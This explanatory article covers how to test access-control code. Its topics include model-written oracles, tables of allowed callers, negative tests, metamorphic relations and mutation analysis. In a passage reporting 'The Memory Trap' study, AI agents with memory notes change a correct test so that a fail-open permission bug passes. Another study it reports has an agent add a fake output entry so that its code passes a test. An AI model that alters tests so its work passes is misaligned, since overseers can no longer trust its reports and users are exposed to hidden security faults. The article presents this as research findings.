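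The results have other limits. The faults were artificial, none of the three projects is about access control, and a stronger model might question the code more often. Mike Papadakis of the University of Luxembourg also co-wrote all three 2026 studies discussed so far, so they do not independently confirm one another.

Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, appear to have found the opposite. They took ten real bugs from a Java library, read how the developers had fixed each one, and wrote the corrected behaviour as a requirement in plain language. Five models turned these requirements into oracles. For four of the five, the oracles matched the requirement more often than the code. The oracles from the best model, DeepSeek-V3, matched the requirement in 88.9% of cases and the code in 85.9%.

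The two findings are compatible because Ma and Eisty never showed their models the code, so the models could not have copied its mistakes. The gap is also small, partly because the code and the requirement agreed in about 96% of cases. The experiment does show that a model can often write a usable oracle from a requirement alone, though ten bugs are too few to estimate how often.

### A correct test rewritten to accept a fault

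An agent can also spoil a correct existing test. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that keep notes between sessions. In ten practice sessions, each agent dealt with a failing test that was out of date. The code was correct and locked against editing, so the right repair was to update the test. In one note written afterwards, Claude Opus 4.7 instructed itself to treat the locked code as the source of truth and change the test to match.

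The researchers then gave it a permission check in which the locked code was wrong:

```python
return perm in PERMS.get(role, PERMS['admin'])
```

This is a fail-open default, like the one in the `ALLOWED` table earlier, except that it gives every unknown role an administrator's permissions. According to the function's documentation, an unknown role should be denied everything, and a correct test checked that a made-up role, `ghost`, could not delete. With its note, Opus 4.7 changed the test's expected answer from `False` to `True`, so the test passed. It mentioned the security bug in its report, but it had removed the check that would have kept the bug visible. Without the note, it left the failing test alone and reported the problem.

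That example rests on four runs. The agent rewrote the test in both runs with the note and in neither run without it. Liang and colleagues also ran the same case with other notes and with four other Claude models. Agents hid the fault in 33 of 60 runs with notes and in none of the 15 runs without notes. In 30 of the 33, the altered test asserted that an unknown role may delete.

The full experiment had 50 broken safeguards, including access checks, expiry checks and fraud checks. With notes, the share of runs in which the agent hid the fault rose from 12% to 77% for Opus 4.7 and from 3% to 82% for Sonnet 5. For Fable 5, the strongest of the five, it rose only from 0% to 5%, although a safety filter cut short many of its sessions. The researchers built these cases so that the habit from the practice sessions would be wrong, and they prevented the agents from repairing the code, so the rates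 do not show how often an agent would hide a fault in ordinary work.

### Writing the tests without the code

The obvious remedy is to write the tests from a description of what the program should do, before the code exists or without looking at it, so that a reversed rule in the code cannot influence the expected answers.

Hamidi and colleagues took tests that had already triggered a fault, removed the assertions, hid the code, and asked a model to write new assertions from the task description. Detection improved by about 6.6% on average. This appears to mean percentage points, since they describe a rise from 1% to 28.6% as their best case and put the largest improvement at 27%. They had selected test suites by three methods, and detection improved only in those selected by mutation testing, which uses deliberate faults to judge tests. They attribute the lack of change in the other suites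 to having changed only the assertions, but this was also true of the suites that improved. They also started with inputs they knew would expose a fault, which an ordinary tester would not have.

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a system in which a model reads the task and a list of relevant security weaknesses, then writes one functional test and one security test. The system freezes both tests before any code is written. A second agent writes the program without seeing the tests. If the program fails a test, the agent receives the error messages. The system keeps a repair only if the program passes a test it had failed and still passes every test it had passed before.

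On 119 programming tasks, this feedback raised the share of programs that both worked and resisted attack from 89.4% to 92.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. For four open models, the average relative gain was 2.6%. Of 2,975 programs, 71 became both functional and secure after repair, and 11 stopped being both. Most of the benefit came from making broken programs work, since 66 of the 71 had not been functional before. Al Mamun and Uddin compared programs with and without this feedback. They did not compare writing tests before the code with writing them after, so their figures do not measure the effect of writing tests first.

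The 11 failures show that an independent test can still be wrong. One task was to write a program that lists the contents of a directory. The generated test required the listing to include the directory's own name, which the standard command does not print. The original program was correct, but the agent added a fake entry to make it pass. In five other cases, the security test rewarded unsafe behaviour.

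Models have difficulty working out a test's expected output from a description. In *Nexus* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2025), the small model GPT-4.1-nano wrote complete tests from descriptions for seven benchmarks. On every benchmark, the expected output was the cause of about 80% or more of the wrong tests, and the input was the cause of the rest. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), two other small models produced expected outputs for competitive-programming problems. On a set of 114 problems, their outputs matched those of accepted solutions only 28% and 50% of the time. An access decision should be easier, because the answer is "allow" or "refuse" and requires no calculation, but none of these studies tested access decisions separately.

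Hiding the code from a model can also make its assertions less accurate. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025) asked two older models to write assertions for 36 real Java bugs. An assertion counted as accurate if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code. The models were accurate 41% of the time when they saw only the test's input, and 54% when they also saw the whole class, the unit of Java code that contained the bug.

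Much of that gain came from a rise in the share of assertions that compiled, from 49% to 76%. Dividing accuracy by the compilation rate gives the share of compiling assertions that were correct, roughly 83% without the class and 70% with it. This suggests that seeing the code helped the models write valid Java but made their expected answers somewhat worse. A test writer may therefore do best when given the functions' names and inputs but not their code, which is close to what Ma and Eisty supplied.

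Even then, the tests can be no better than the description. Suppose the owner of the school application writes only "students must not be able to delete grades". One model could write Version C from that sentence, and another model that has never seen the code could write a test that checks that a student is refused. The test would pass, although neither the code nor the test accounts for the visitor.

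## Tests that check who is refused as well as who is let in

An owner is less likely to forget the visitor when filling in a table that has a column for every kind of caller and a row for every operation. Each cell gives the right answer to one kind of request, so the finished table is a test oracle for access decisions. Part of the table for the school-records application might look like this:

| Operation | Visitor | Student | Record's teacher | Administrator |
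|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create an account | allow | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Read a grade | refuse | own grade only | allow | allow |
| Change a grade | refuse | refuse | allow | refuse |
| Delete a grade | refuse | refuse | allow | allow |

### Changing only the caller

Each "allow" cell becomes a test that the operation succeeds, and each "refuse" cell becomes a *negative test*, which checks that the application refuses the caller. The tests for an operation should differ only in who makes the request. For example, if a test has a student try to delete grade number 999 and no such grade exists, the deletion fails and the test passes, even if the application has no guard. If a teacher can delete a grade and a student cannot delete an identical one, the difference in results must be due to who made the request.

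This precaution matters more for websites. A web server normally returns code 403 when the caller lacks permission and 404 when the record does not exist. But the HTTP standard also lets a server return 404 to hide a record, as Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2026) point out in *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks*. A negative test may therefore have to accept 404 as a refusal, and only the matching test with a permitted caller shows that the record exists.

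In Python, the tests for deleting a grade could be:

```python
CALLERS = [visitor, student, teacher, admin, stranger]
MAY_DELETE = [teacher, admin]

@pytest.mark.parametrize("caller", CALLERS)
def test_delete_grade(caller):
    grade = create_grade(teacher)
    if caller in MAY_DELETE:
        delete_grade(caller, grade)
        assert not exists(grade)
    else:
        with pytest.raises(Forbidden):
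            delete_grade(caller, grade)
        assert exists(grade)
```

The `parametrize` line runs the test once for each caller, with a new grade each time. `stranger` is an account with a made-up role, which exposes fail-open defaults and incomplete deny lists. The last line catches a guard that raises its error only after the grade has been deleted.

Even two of these tests can expose a lot. The next table shows what happens when a tester tries the teacher, who should succeed, and one caller who should fail:

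| Faulty guard | Teacher and student | Teacher and visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Version A (every decision reversed) | caught | caught |
| Version B (refuses anyone logged in) | caught | caught |
| Version C (refuses only students) | missed | caught |
| Guard that only checks for a login | caught | missed |
| No guard | caught | caught |

Either pair of tests catches any guard that treats every caller alike, because such a guard must fail one of the two. But a negative test for one kind of caller doesn't check the others, so each kind that the owner wants to keep out needs its own negative test.

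### How the number of tests grows

With four kinds of caller and ten operations, the complete table has 40 cells. Ownership rules add two more columns. A student may read only their own grade, and a teacher may delete grades only in their own records, so the tests need two students and two teachers. That makes six kinds of caller and 60 cells.

Conditions multiply the number of cells again. If access can depend on whether the term is open and whether the grade is under appeal, each cell splits into four. In general, *K* kinds of caller, *O* operations and *c* yes-or-no conditions give K × O × 2ᶜ cells, which is 240 here. The actual number is usually smaller because few operations depend on every condition. For example, whether the term is open affects changing a grade but not reading one.

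The 240 short tests run quickly, but a person has to decide the expected result of each. Based on the code above, that person can save work by listing only the callers to admit and expecting a refusal for everyone else. If the tests also take their list of roles from the application, a new role such as "parent" gets a test that expects a refusal for every operation. If a parent is let in, that test fails until the owner fixes the guard or adds parents to the list.

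### Proving that a request succeeded

A test must also check whether the request had any effect, and the server's reply can be misleading. For example, a site might send the caller back to the home page whether it deleted the record or refused to. Liu and colleagues therefore checked the data itself in their study of automated repair.

Liu and colleagues detect an unauthorized read by putting a long random marker in the victim's record, sending the attacker's request, and searching the response for the marker. Nobody could guess the marker, so finding it proves that the attacker read the record. Some other tools compare the attacker's response with the victim's and report a fault if the two are similar enough. Liu and colleagues avoided that method because a fixed similarity threshold causes false alarms.

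An unauthorized write often leaves no trace in the response. For a change to a grade, their method would work like this:

1. The test creates a grade with a known value.
2. The attacker sends a request to replace that value with a random marker.
3. The test reads the grade directly from the database. If the marker is there and the old value has gone, the attack succeeded.
4. The test also opens the grade through the application as the victim, to confirm that the change is visible there.
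5. The test undoes its changes, so that later tests start from the same data.

Tests for a legitimate caller reverse these checks and pass if the marker appears. They also make the tests for attackers more trustworthy. A missing marker could mean that the guard refused the attacker or that the server crashed, but a crash would make the legitimate caller's test fail too.

### Two-sided tests in the repair benchmark

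Liu and colleagues used these checks to build a benchmark of 46 real access-control vulnerabilities in six open-source web applications written in four programming languages. Each vulnerability comes with one program that carries out the attack and another that tests legitimate use of the same feature. They named the benchmark BAC-Bench, but a separate benchmark for detecting such faults has the same name, so "the repair benchmark" is a clearer label.

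The task is to write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. A patch counts as a repair only if it blocks the reported attack and still accepts every legitimate request that the original code accepted. The systems received a description of the vulnerability and the attack, but no attack code or internet access. Each system tried to repair each vulnerability three times.

| System | Vulnerabilities repaired |
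|---|---|
| Eight language models, one reply each (average) | 37.68% |
| The same eight, with error messages when a patch did not apply (average) | 51.18% |
| The same eight, also able to browse the application's code (average) | 66.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the eight with both aids | 75.36% |
| Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.5 | 76.81% |
| Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.99% |

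The 37.68% is a poor measure of how well the models understand access control. In that set-up, 37.5% of the patches failed before any test ran because of mistakes such as a wrong line count in the patch's header. The gap between the best model with both aids and Claude Code is small compared with the variation in Claude Code's own results, which ranged from 71.74% to 84.78% over three runs.

Across all these set-ups, 2,735 patches applied cleanly and compiled where necessary. They divide as follows:

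| | Legitimate use still worked | Legitimate use broke |
|---|---|---|
| Attack blocked | 1,925 | 169 |
| Attack still worked | 588 | 53 |

Someone who tested only whether the patches blocked the attack would have accepted 2,094 of them, including 169 (8%) that broke legitimate use. Someone who tested only legitimate use would have accepted 2,513, including 23% that left the attack open. Liu and colleagues mention that some patches blocked the attack by refusing every user. They do not count these separately, but such patches belong among the 169 that broke legitimate use.

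They also had a language model classify what went wrong in each failed patch, and three doctoral students checked a sample of 108. The model's labels matched the students' majority view 96.3% of the time. Among the 169 patches that blocked the attack but broke legitimate use, 72% had the wrong rule and 56% implemented a rule unreliably, with many having both faults. Among the 588 that preserved legitimate use but didn't block the attack, 81% had the wrong rule and 46% left at least one vulnerable operation unprotected.

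Some of the failed patches look like working protection. DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote an ownership check for the note-taking application Usememos, but put it in a function that the vulnerable route never calls. Kimi K2.7-Code wrote a guard to stop people with disabled accounts from re-enabling them in XWiki, a wiki platform. The guard read a property called `disabled` and defaulted to 0 ("not disabled") if it was missing. XWiki records the status in a property called `active`, so the guard could not detect a disabled account.

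The applications' own developers made similar mistakes. Five of the official patches failed at least one test, and three of the five broke legitimate use. One was for OpenEMR, a medical-records system in which patients could reach other people's appointments. The patch searched the patient's list of appointments for the requested one, using a function that returns the position of the match. The first position is 0, which PHP treats as false, so for nearly two years the patch refused patients access to the first appointment on their own list.

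Another OpenEMR patch was supposed to keep receptionists away from prescriptions, but it looked up the permission under the wrong name and refused doctors too. The developers released a correction almost two months later, the day after a user complained. In both cases the attack no longer worked, so a test that only tried the attack would have passed.

A patch can also pass both tests and leave an operation unprotected, because the tests cover only the operations someone thought to include. The official patch for Apache InLong, a data-integration system, protected the ordinary delete operation but not a second one called `forceDelete`. Some of the models' patches protected both. Liu and colleagues confirmed that `forceDelete` was still vulnerable more than three years after the official patch, and reported it. A table of operations therefore needs a row for every way to reach the same data.

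The results are limited because 20 of the 46 vulnerabilities come from Usememos, and most date from around 2022, so the models may have seen them in training. The benchmark also starts from known wrongful permits, which makes it poorly suited to inverted guards. Version B already refuses the teacher and the administrator, so a patch that made it refuse everyone would block the visitor without newly refusing any legitimate user. That patch would count as a repair under the study's definition. To repair an inverted guard, a patch must also let in the people it wrongly refused, so the legitimate-use tests must fail on the original code, whereas Liu and colleagues required theirs to pass on it.

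### Checks that need no complete policy

When nobody has filled in the table, a tester can still compare the application's answers to related requests, a method called *metamorphic testing*. *Metamorphic Testing for Web System Security* (Bayati Chaleshtari, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a program that finds the shortest path between two points on a map where every road runs both ways. Checking that a path is the shortest may be impractical, but the shortest path from A to B must be as long as the shortest path from B to A. If the program returns paths of different lengths, it has a fault. A rule like this, which connects the results of several runs, is called a *metamorphic relation*.

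A simple test for access control ranks callers from least to most privileged, for example visitor, student, teacher, administrator. If the application allows a request from one caller, it should allow the same request from anyone ranked higher. When a less privileged caller gets in and a more privileged one does not, something is probably wrong.

All three faulty versions of the guard break this relation. Version A admits the student and refuses the teacher. Versions B and C both admit the visitor and refuse the student. Of the 16 possible tables of decisions for deleting a grade, only five satisfy the relation:

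| Visitor | Student | Teacher | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| refuse | refuse | refuse | allow |
| refuse | refuse | allow | allow |
| refuse | allow | allow | allow |
| allow | allow | allow | allow |

With *n* ranked callers, *n* + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible allow/refuse tables satisfy the relation. It therefore rules out most faulty guards before anyone writes down a policy, but it misses a guard that admits everybody, refuses everybody, or checks only for a login.

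Two ordinary tests fill this gap. If the student cannot delete the grade and the teacher can, only the correct table also satisfies the relation, as long as the ranking is right for the operation. Without the relation, the same two tests missed Version C because neither tried the visitor.

The relation also catches the full inversion of any rule that follows the ranking, unless the rule treats all callers alike. The correct rule refuses some lower-ranked caller and admits a higher-ranked one, so its inversion admits the lower-ranked caller and refuses the higher-ranked one.

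The ranking does not suit every operation. Only visitors need to create an account, so a correct sign-up page admits them and may refuse everyone else. The table at the start of this section also lets the record's teacher, but not the administrator, change a grade. This is *separation of duties*, which splits powers among people so that nobody can do everything. The relation would raise a false alarm for both operations. Ownership also makes some callers hard to rank. A student may read their own grade while a teacher from another class may not, yet neither clearly outranks the other. A tester can list such operations as exceptions, but the relation then no longer checks them, so each needs its own tests.

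### Relations tested on real applications

Bayati Chaleshtari and colleagues used a different relation, which relies on the application's own pages instead of a policy. Their tool logs in as each test user and records which web addresses the pages offer that user. It then picks an address offered to one user but not to another, and requests it as both users. The two responses should differ. If they are the same, the second user has probably reached something meant only for the first. To avoid false alarms, the tool skips cases where the second user is a supervisor of the first, such as an administrator.

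The relation also accepts any case where the first user gets an error, which would hide many inverted guards. Suppose the school application shows a delete button only to the teacher and the administrator. Under Versions A and B, both get an error when they use it, so the relation reports nothing. With a visitor as the second user, it would report Version C and a missing guard, as long as the test restored the grade between the two requests. Ranking the callers and comparing their pages therefore catch different faults.

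The researchers wrote 76 relations for many types of vulnerability and tried them on Jenkins, which automates software builds, and Joomla, which manages website content. The tool found 12 of 14 vulnerabilities, but it had discovered four of the 14 itself. Of the ten that other people had already reported, it found eight. Those ten came from a list of 36. The researchers judged that their relations could address 13 of the 36, and they managed to reproduce ten of those. Some of the 14, such as the lack of a rule requiring strong passwords, had nothing to do with permissions.

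No more than 0.19% of the generated inputs produced false alarms. Most arose because the automatic exploration of the pages missed some addresses that Jenkins offered to every user, so the tool treated those addresses as forbidden to some users. The exploration also could not perform certain actions, and without five short scripts that the researchers wrote for them, the tool found only nine of the 14.

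Most relations ran within a few hours, but a few took more than 14 because they combined many users, addresses and input values. This is the K × O × 2ᶜ problem in a different form.

Sahin and colleagues also work without a written policy. They extended EvoMaster, a tool that generates requests to web services automatically, and it needs only a description of the service's operations and logins for at least two users. It infers the rules from the service's refusals. One of its checks looks for logged-in users whom the service treats as if they had not logged in, which is close to what Version B does. The check has three parts:

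- A user gets code 401, meaning "not logged in", from one operation.
- The same user succeeds with a different operation.
- That second operation has refused somebody else or an earlier request, so it does require a login.

The user's login is therefore valid, and the 401 was a mistake. Sahin and colleagues class this as a usability fault, not a security fault. This would expose Version B only if the guard sent a 401. If the guard sent a 403, meaning "not permitted", these responses would not show that the teacher should have had access.

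### A one-sided relation for generated code

In *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code*, Peng, Wang and Zhu (2026) checked 3,700 pieces of Python and C code against nine security relations. Five small open models wrote the code from 148 prompts. One relation replaces the user with an unauthorized one and requires the program to reject the request. It applied to 848 pieces of code, of which 536 (63.2%) failed. Four widely used code scanners found none of these failures.

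Instead of running the code, Peng and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each piece, decide whether the relation was relevant, and judge what the code would do. They reviewed only 36 pieces by hand, in a pilot, so the 63.2% depends heavily on that model's judgement. The prompts also asked for short pieces of code, and another part of a complete application might have done the checking.

The relation covers only refusals, and the study has no matching relation for authorized users, so a program that rejected every user would pass. Like the audits of AI-built applications, the study also cannot distinguish missing checks from inverted guards.

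### Answers derived from a written policy

Some organisations write their access rules in a *policy language*, such as XACML, which is separate from the application's code. A program called a policy decision point reads the XACML policy and answers each request. *An automated model-based test oracle for access control systems* (Bertolino, Daoudagh and colleagues, 2018) describes XACMET, which works out the expected answers from the same policy.

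Suppose the school's policy for changing grades has two rules. Rule 1 refuses all changes after the term closes, and rule 2 allows changes by the record's teacher. A setting called `deny-overrides` gives refusals priority when the rules conflict. XACMET turns the policy into a graph and lists every path through it, with the answer at the end of each path:

| Rule 1 applies | Rule 2 applies | Expected answer |
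|---|---|---|
| yes | no | refuse |
| yes | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | allow |
| no | no | no rule applies |

For each test request, XACMET takes the expected answer from the first path in the list that fits the request. The tester then compares it with the policy decision point's answer. The order of the list depends on how the policy resolves conflicts, so refusals come first under `deny-overrides`.

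Bertolino and colleagues checked XACMET against 98 official XACML tests with known answers, and it got all of them right. They left out tests for features XACMET did not support, including most of those for functions and for combining rules. They also ran several hundred requests through three existing policy decision points, and XACMET agreed with the majority answer every time.

This method assumes that the written policy is correct. If the policy's author typed "Deny" instead of "Permit" in rule 2, XACMET would set refusal as the expected answer to the teacher's request, the policy decision point would refuse it, and the test would pass. XACMET can find faults in the program that applies the policy, but detecting a reversed rule in the policy requires an expected answer from another source, such as the owner's table.

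The application must also handle the answer correctly. When a visitor tries to change a grade during term, neither rule applies, and the policy gives no decision. If the application treats that as permission, the visitor can change the grade even though the policy and the policy decision point both work as intended. Only a test that sends the visitor's request to the application itself would find this error.

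## Mutation analysis: would the tests notice a reversed rule?

An owner can check the tests for an access rule by breaking the rule on purpose. If every test still passes, none of them detects that fault. *Mutation analysis* does this systematically by introducing many small faults.

### How mutation analysis works

Ennahbaoui and El Hajji (2013), in *Mutation Analysis for Security*, describe the procedure, which starts from a program that passes its tests:

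1. A tool makes many copies of the program and changes one small thing in each, such as `<` to `>`. Each altered copy is a *mutant*.
2. The tool runs the tests on every mutant. If a test fails, the tests have detected (or "killed") that mutant.
3. The tester looks at the survivors and sets aside *equivalent mutants*, which behave exactly like the original.
4. The tester writes new tests for the remaining survivors and repeats the process until the score is high enough.

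The *mutation score* is the share of non-equivalent mutants that the tests detect:

mutation score = detected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant is written differently from the original code but behaves the same way. If a guard admits callers with `caller.rank >= 2`, changing the condition to `caller.rank > 1` has no effect, because ranks are whole numbers. No test can detect this change, so counting it would lower the score unfairly. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5–20% of mutants are equivalent, and notes that no general method can identify them all. Equivalent mutants are easier to identify in access rules than in most code. When a guard has only a few kinds of caller and condition, a tester can write out the mutant's table of decisions and compare it with the original's.

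### One mutant for each decision

The rule for deleting a grade is `caller.role == "admin" or caller.id == grade.teacher_id`. It allows the administrator and the teacher and denies the student and the visitor, so four mutants reverse exactly one of these decisions each. Two mutants remove a condition, which locks out either the administrator or the teacher. The other two add a condition that lets in either the student or the visitor.

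| Mutant | Tests of teacher and administrator | Student added | Visitor added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the teacher | detected | detected | detected |
| Refuses the administrator | detected | detected | detected |
| Allows the student | missed | detected | detected |
| Allows the visitor | missed | missed | detected |
| Mutation score | 2/4 (50%) | 3/4 (75%) | 4/4 (100%) |

Tests can reach 100% line coverage with a mutation score of only 50%. A test in which the teacher deletes a grade runs the line that deletes it, and a test in which the student tries to do the same runs the line that raises the error. Together, the two tests run every line but detect only two of the four mutants. If a library function raises the error, as in `require(may_delete(caller, grade))`, the tests for the teacher and the administrator are also enough to cover all of the application's own code.

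A mutation score can mislead in the same way if the tool makes the wrong mutants. General-purpose tools usually alter what is already in the code. Five typical edits to this guard would be:

- changing `or` to `and`
- changing the first `==` to `!=`
- changing the second `==` to `!=`
- removing `not` from the `if` statement
- replacing `"admin"` with a meaningless word

Each of these edits locks out the teacher, the administrator or both, so the tests for those two callers detect all five and the score is 100%, even though neither test tries a student or a visitor. A sixth edit that deletes the guard would go undetected, and the score would fall to 83%. None of the six edits admits only the visitor, because the original rule contains no mention of visitors for the tool to alter.

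### Two assumptions about faults

Real faults are not always small edits, so using mutation analysis to judge tests requires some justification. Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Test vs Mutant*, name the two usual assumptions. The *competent programmer hypothesis* holds that programmers write nearly correct code, so real faults resemble small edits. The *coupling effect* holds that tests that detect all the simple faults will also detect more complex ones.

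Model-written code only partly fits the competent programmer hypothesis. Version A is one word away from the correct guard, and the fail-open default in the memory experiment differed from a safe one by a single expression. But in the audit of 200 applications, an agent left 11 older routes without a check, which takes 11 changes to repair. In the application that Sygnia tested, the server never established who was making the request, and no edit to an existing condition would fix that. A mutation tool can imitate a missing guard only where the code already has one to delete.

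Whether the coupling effect holds depends on which simple faults the tool uses. If each fault is a single reversed decision, the effect follows from the table and needs no assumption. Only a test of the visitor can detect the mutant that reverses only the visitor's decision, and the same is true for each of the other callers. Tests that detect all four mutants must therefore check all four callers, so they also detect all 15 wrong tables, each of which gives at least one caller the wrong answer. The effect fails with the five typical edits, because the tests of the teacher and the administrator detect all five but miss Version C.

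There is little direct evidence on model-written code. The test suites that Hamidi and colleagues selected by mutation testing were no better than their other suites at detecting the hardest model-written faults. This shows that a suite can be chosen for its sensitivity to mutants and still miss a model's real mistakes, though it does not refute the coupling effect in general.

### Mutants made for access rules

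Researchers have designed edits, called *mutation operators*, specifically for access policies. Le Traon, Mouelhi and Baudry (2007) defined a set for security policies, and this line of work includes the five kinds in the table below. To apply them, suppose the school writes its policy for deleting a grade as three rules and a default:

1. The record's teacher may delete the grade.
2. An administrator may delete the grade.
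3. A student may not delete the grade.
4. If no rule applies, refuse.

| Operator | Example | Callers whose decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a permission into a prohibition | Rule 1 refuses the teacher | Teacher |
| Turn a prohibition into a permission | Rule 3 admits the student | Student |
| Replace one role with another | Rule 2 names visitors instead of administrators | Administrator and visitor |
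| Add a rule | A visitor may delete the grade | Visitor |
| Change the default | If no rule applies, allow | Visitor |

Tests of the teacher and the administrator detect two of these five mutants. Adding a test of the student brings the total to three, and adding a test of the visitor brings it to five. The mutant with the changed default is Version C, since it refuses students and admits everyone else. Deleting rule 3 would produce an equivalent mutant, because the default already refuses students.

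Le Traon and colleagues used a library application to study how well ordinary functional tests check a policy. They note that these tests exercise many security mechanisms, because the rules are tied to the application's functions, but are not designed to test them. Their results supported writing separate security tests. In a related study of library software, *Mutation Analysis for Security Tests Qualification* (2007), Mouelhi, Le Traon and Baudry ranked the mutation operators by how hard their mutants were to detect.

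*Transforming and selecting functional test cases for security policy testing* describes a two-step method that mutates the policy to adapt existing functional tests for policy testing. In *Model-Based Tests for Access Control Policies*, Pretschner, Mouelhi and Le Traon generated tests from the policy itself. Tests from some of their strategies detected considerably more mutants than the same number of random tests.

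### What rule coverage misses

*A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (Martin and Xie, 2007) measured how many mutants a set of requests detects when the requests cover most of the rules in a policy written in XACML, the language described earlier. The paper divides faults into two groups. *Syntactic* faults are slips, such as a mistyped resource name, that make a rule apply too widely or not at all. *Semantic* faults are mistakes in the policy's logic, such as reversing a rule's answer or choosing the wrong way to settle conflicts between rules.

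They give an example of a semantic fault from Fedora, a system for managing digital collections. The first rule of a simplified Fedora policy refuses three named accounts, and the second allows everyone. Under the setting `first-applicable`, the first matching rule decides, so the three accounts are refused. If someone changes the setting to `permit-overrides`, any permission overrides any refusal, so the second rule lets the three accounts in even though both rules are unchanged.

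Martin and Xie defined 11 operators, eight for syntactic faults and three for semantic ones, and applied them to 11 policies. They compared three sets of requests: 50 random requests for each policy, a small selection from those 50 with the same coverage, and requests generated by their tool Cirg, which reverses one rule at a time and searches for a request whose answer changes.

| Requests | Average number | Rules covered | Mutants detected |
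|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 88.8% | 47.1% |
| Selected from the random requests | 3.6 | 88.8% | 38.3% |
| Cirg | 5.6 | 98.6% | 59.0% |

These are averages over the 11 policies, and results for single policies could be much worse. For one Fedora policy, the six selected requests covered 92% of the rules but detected only 10 of 157 mutants. Cirg needed about a ninth as many requests as the random method and still detected more mutants, because it aimed each request at a particular rule.

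Reversed rules were among the easiest faults to detect. The requests caught at least 90% of the mutants that turned a permission into a refusal or vice versa. Changes to how rules combine were the hardest to detect, with less than 11% caught, although some of those mutants may have been equivalent. Martin and Xie could not identify all the equivalent mutants and left them in the totals, so the true mutation scores would be somewhat higher.

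The 90% figure is weaker evidence about ordinary test suites than it seems. Martin and Xie counted a mutant as detected if any request got different answers from the mutant and the original policy. The writer of an ordinary test must also decide which answer is right, a step their comparison didn't require.

### Errors planted in translated policies

Mutation analysis can also evaluate checks that are not ordinary tests. Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Text2NGAC*, built a system in which language models translate policy sentences into formal rules. The rules form a graph that links groups of users to groups of resources. Five automatic checks then ask whether:

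- every sentence has a matching rule
- every rule connects the right types of things
- no rule contradicts another
- every automatic response has a trigger
- no rule appears twice

The researchers planted faults in the graphs from four sets of documents, which covered healthcare, conference management and university registration. With eight operators designed around the checks, the checks detected 915 of 918 mutants (99.7%). A high rate was likely, because each operator broke something that a check looked for. Habib and colleagues therefore added four operators based on mistakes that their system had really made:

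| Planted mistake | Detected |
|---|---|
| A resource labelled as a group of users, or the reverse | 119 of 120 (99.2%) |
| A permission moved to a neighbouring resource | 58 of 60 (96.7%) |
| A permission recorded as membership of a group | 117 of 120 (97.5%) |
| A permission widened to the whole group that contains the resource | 11 of 120 (9.2%) |

The 9.2% applies only to widened permissions, not to errors of meaning in general. The checks detected 69 (37.7%) of the 183 planted faults that gave too much access in a plausible way.

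A widened permission in the school application might let a student read the whole gradebook when the sentence allowed only the student's own grade. A test based on the sentence would still pass, because the student can still read that grade. Catching the fault would require a test that the student *cannot* read anyone else's grade. In the hospital documents, a permission meant for a patient's ID number could widen to the whole record, including the patient's password and security question.

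The checks did better on reversed rules, detecting all 120 mutants in which a permission became a prohibition. No operator turned a prohibition into a permission, which is the more dangerous reversal. The closest one added a permission alongside an existing prohibition, but in this type of policy the prohibition still takes precedence. The documents also contained only 23 prohibitions to reverse in 725 policy sentences.

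The experiment still helped improve the checks. In two of the document sets, they at first missed all 60 mutants with an invented permission, because the tests came from the policy sentences and no sentence mentioned the invented rules. Habib and colleagues then required every permission and prohibition to include a reference to its source sentence, and the checks detected all 60. This requirement would not catch a model's misreading of a real sentence, because the wrong rule would still have a source. The 120 mutants with widened permissions also had sources. In a trial, a further check that looked for a narrower resource in the source sentence flagged 114 of them, along with 2% to 5% of the correct permissions. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a later system by three of the researchers, in which a model compares each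 rule with its sentence.

### Mutants written by language models

A language model can write a mutant that admits visitors even when the code never mentions them. It can also read the existing tests and look for a fault that they miss. Kiele and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They gave five models a task description, a correct solution and its basic tests, and asked for one subtle bug that would still pass all the tests.

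Each task also had a much larger set of tests that the models did not see. A mutant counted as a verified fault if it passed the basic tests and failed at least one of the hidden ones. This ruled out both obvious bugs and equivalent mutants.

| Source of the mutants | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Models that saw the basic tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| Models that did not see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
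| mutmut, a tool with fixed edits | 4.4% | 5.7% |

The instructions seem to matter as well as the tests. In an earlier study of Java code, adding the tests to the prompt made the mutants slightly worse. Kiele and colleagues suspect this happened because the prompt gave the tests only as background and did not ask the model to write mutants that would pass them.

A model given the tests of the teacher and the administrator might answer such a request with Version C. The school has no large hidden test suite to confirm that this is a fault, so someone has to judge each surviving mutant. For an access rule, the owner can do this without reading code, by answering a short question such as "May someone without an account delete a grade?" The answer also fills a gap in the table of intended decisions.

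Other researchers have tried to make mutants more like real bugs. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes SMART, a system that searches 130,000 past bug fixes for code similar to the code it is about to change. It shows the model the closest matches as examples. The researchers also trained the models on 13,760 mutants that behaved like known bugs.

They evaluated SMART on 1,991 real bugs in Java programs, asking whether the tests that expose a real bug also detect the mutants. On this measure SMART scored 92.61%, compared with 57.86% for the best earlier method. They also measured how closely each mutant resembled the real bug, by comparing the tests that fail on each:

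similarity = (tests that fail on both) / √(tests that fail on the mutant × tests that fail on the bug)

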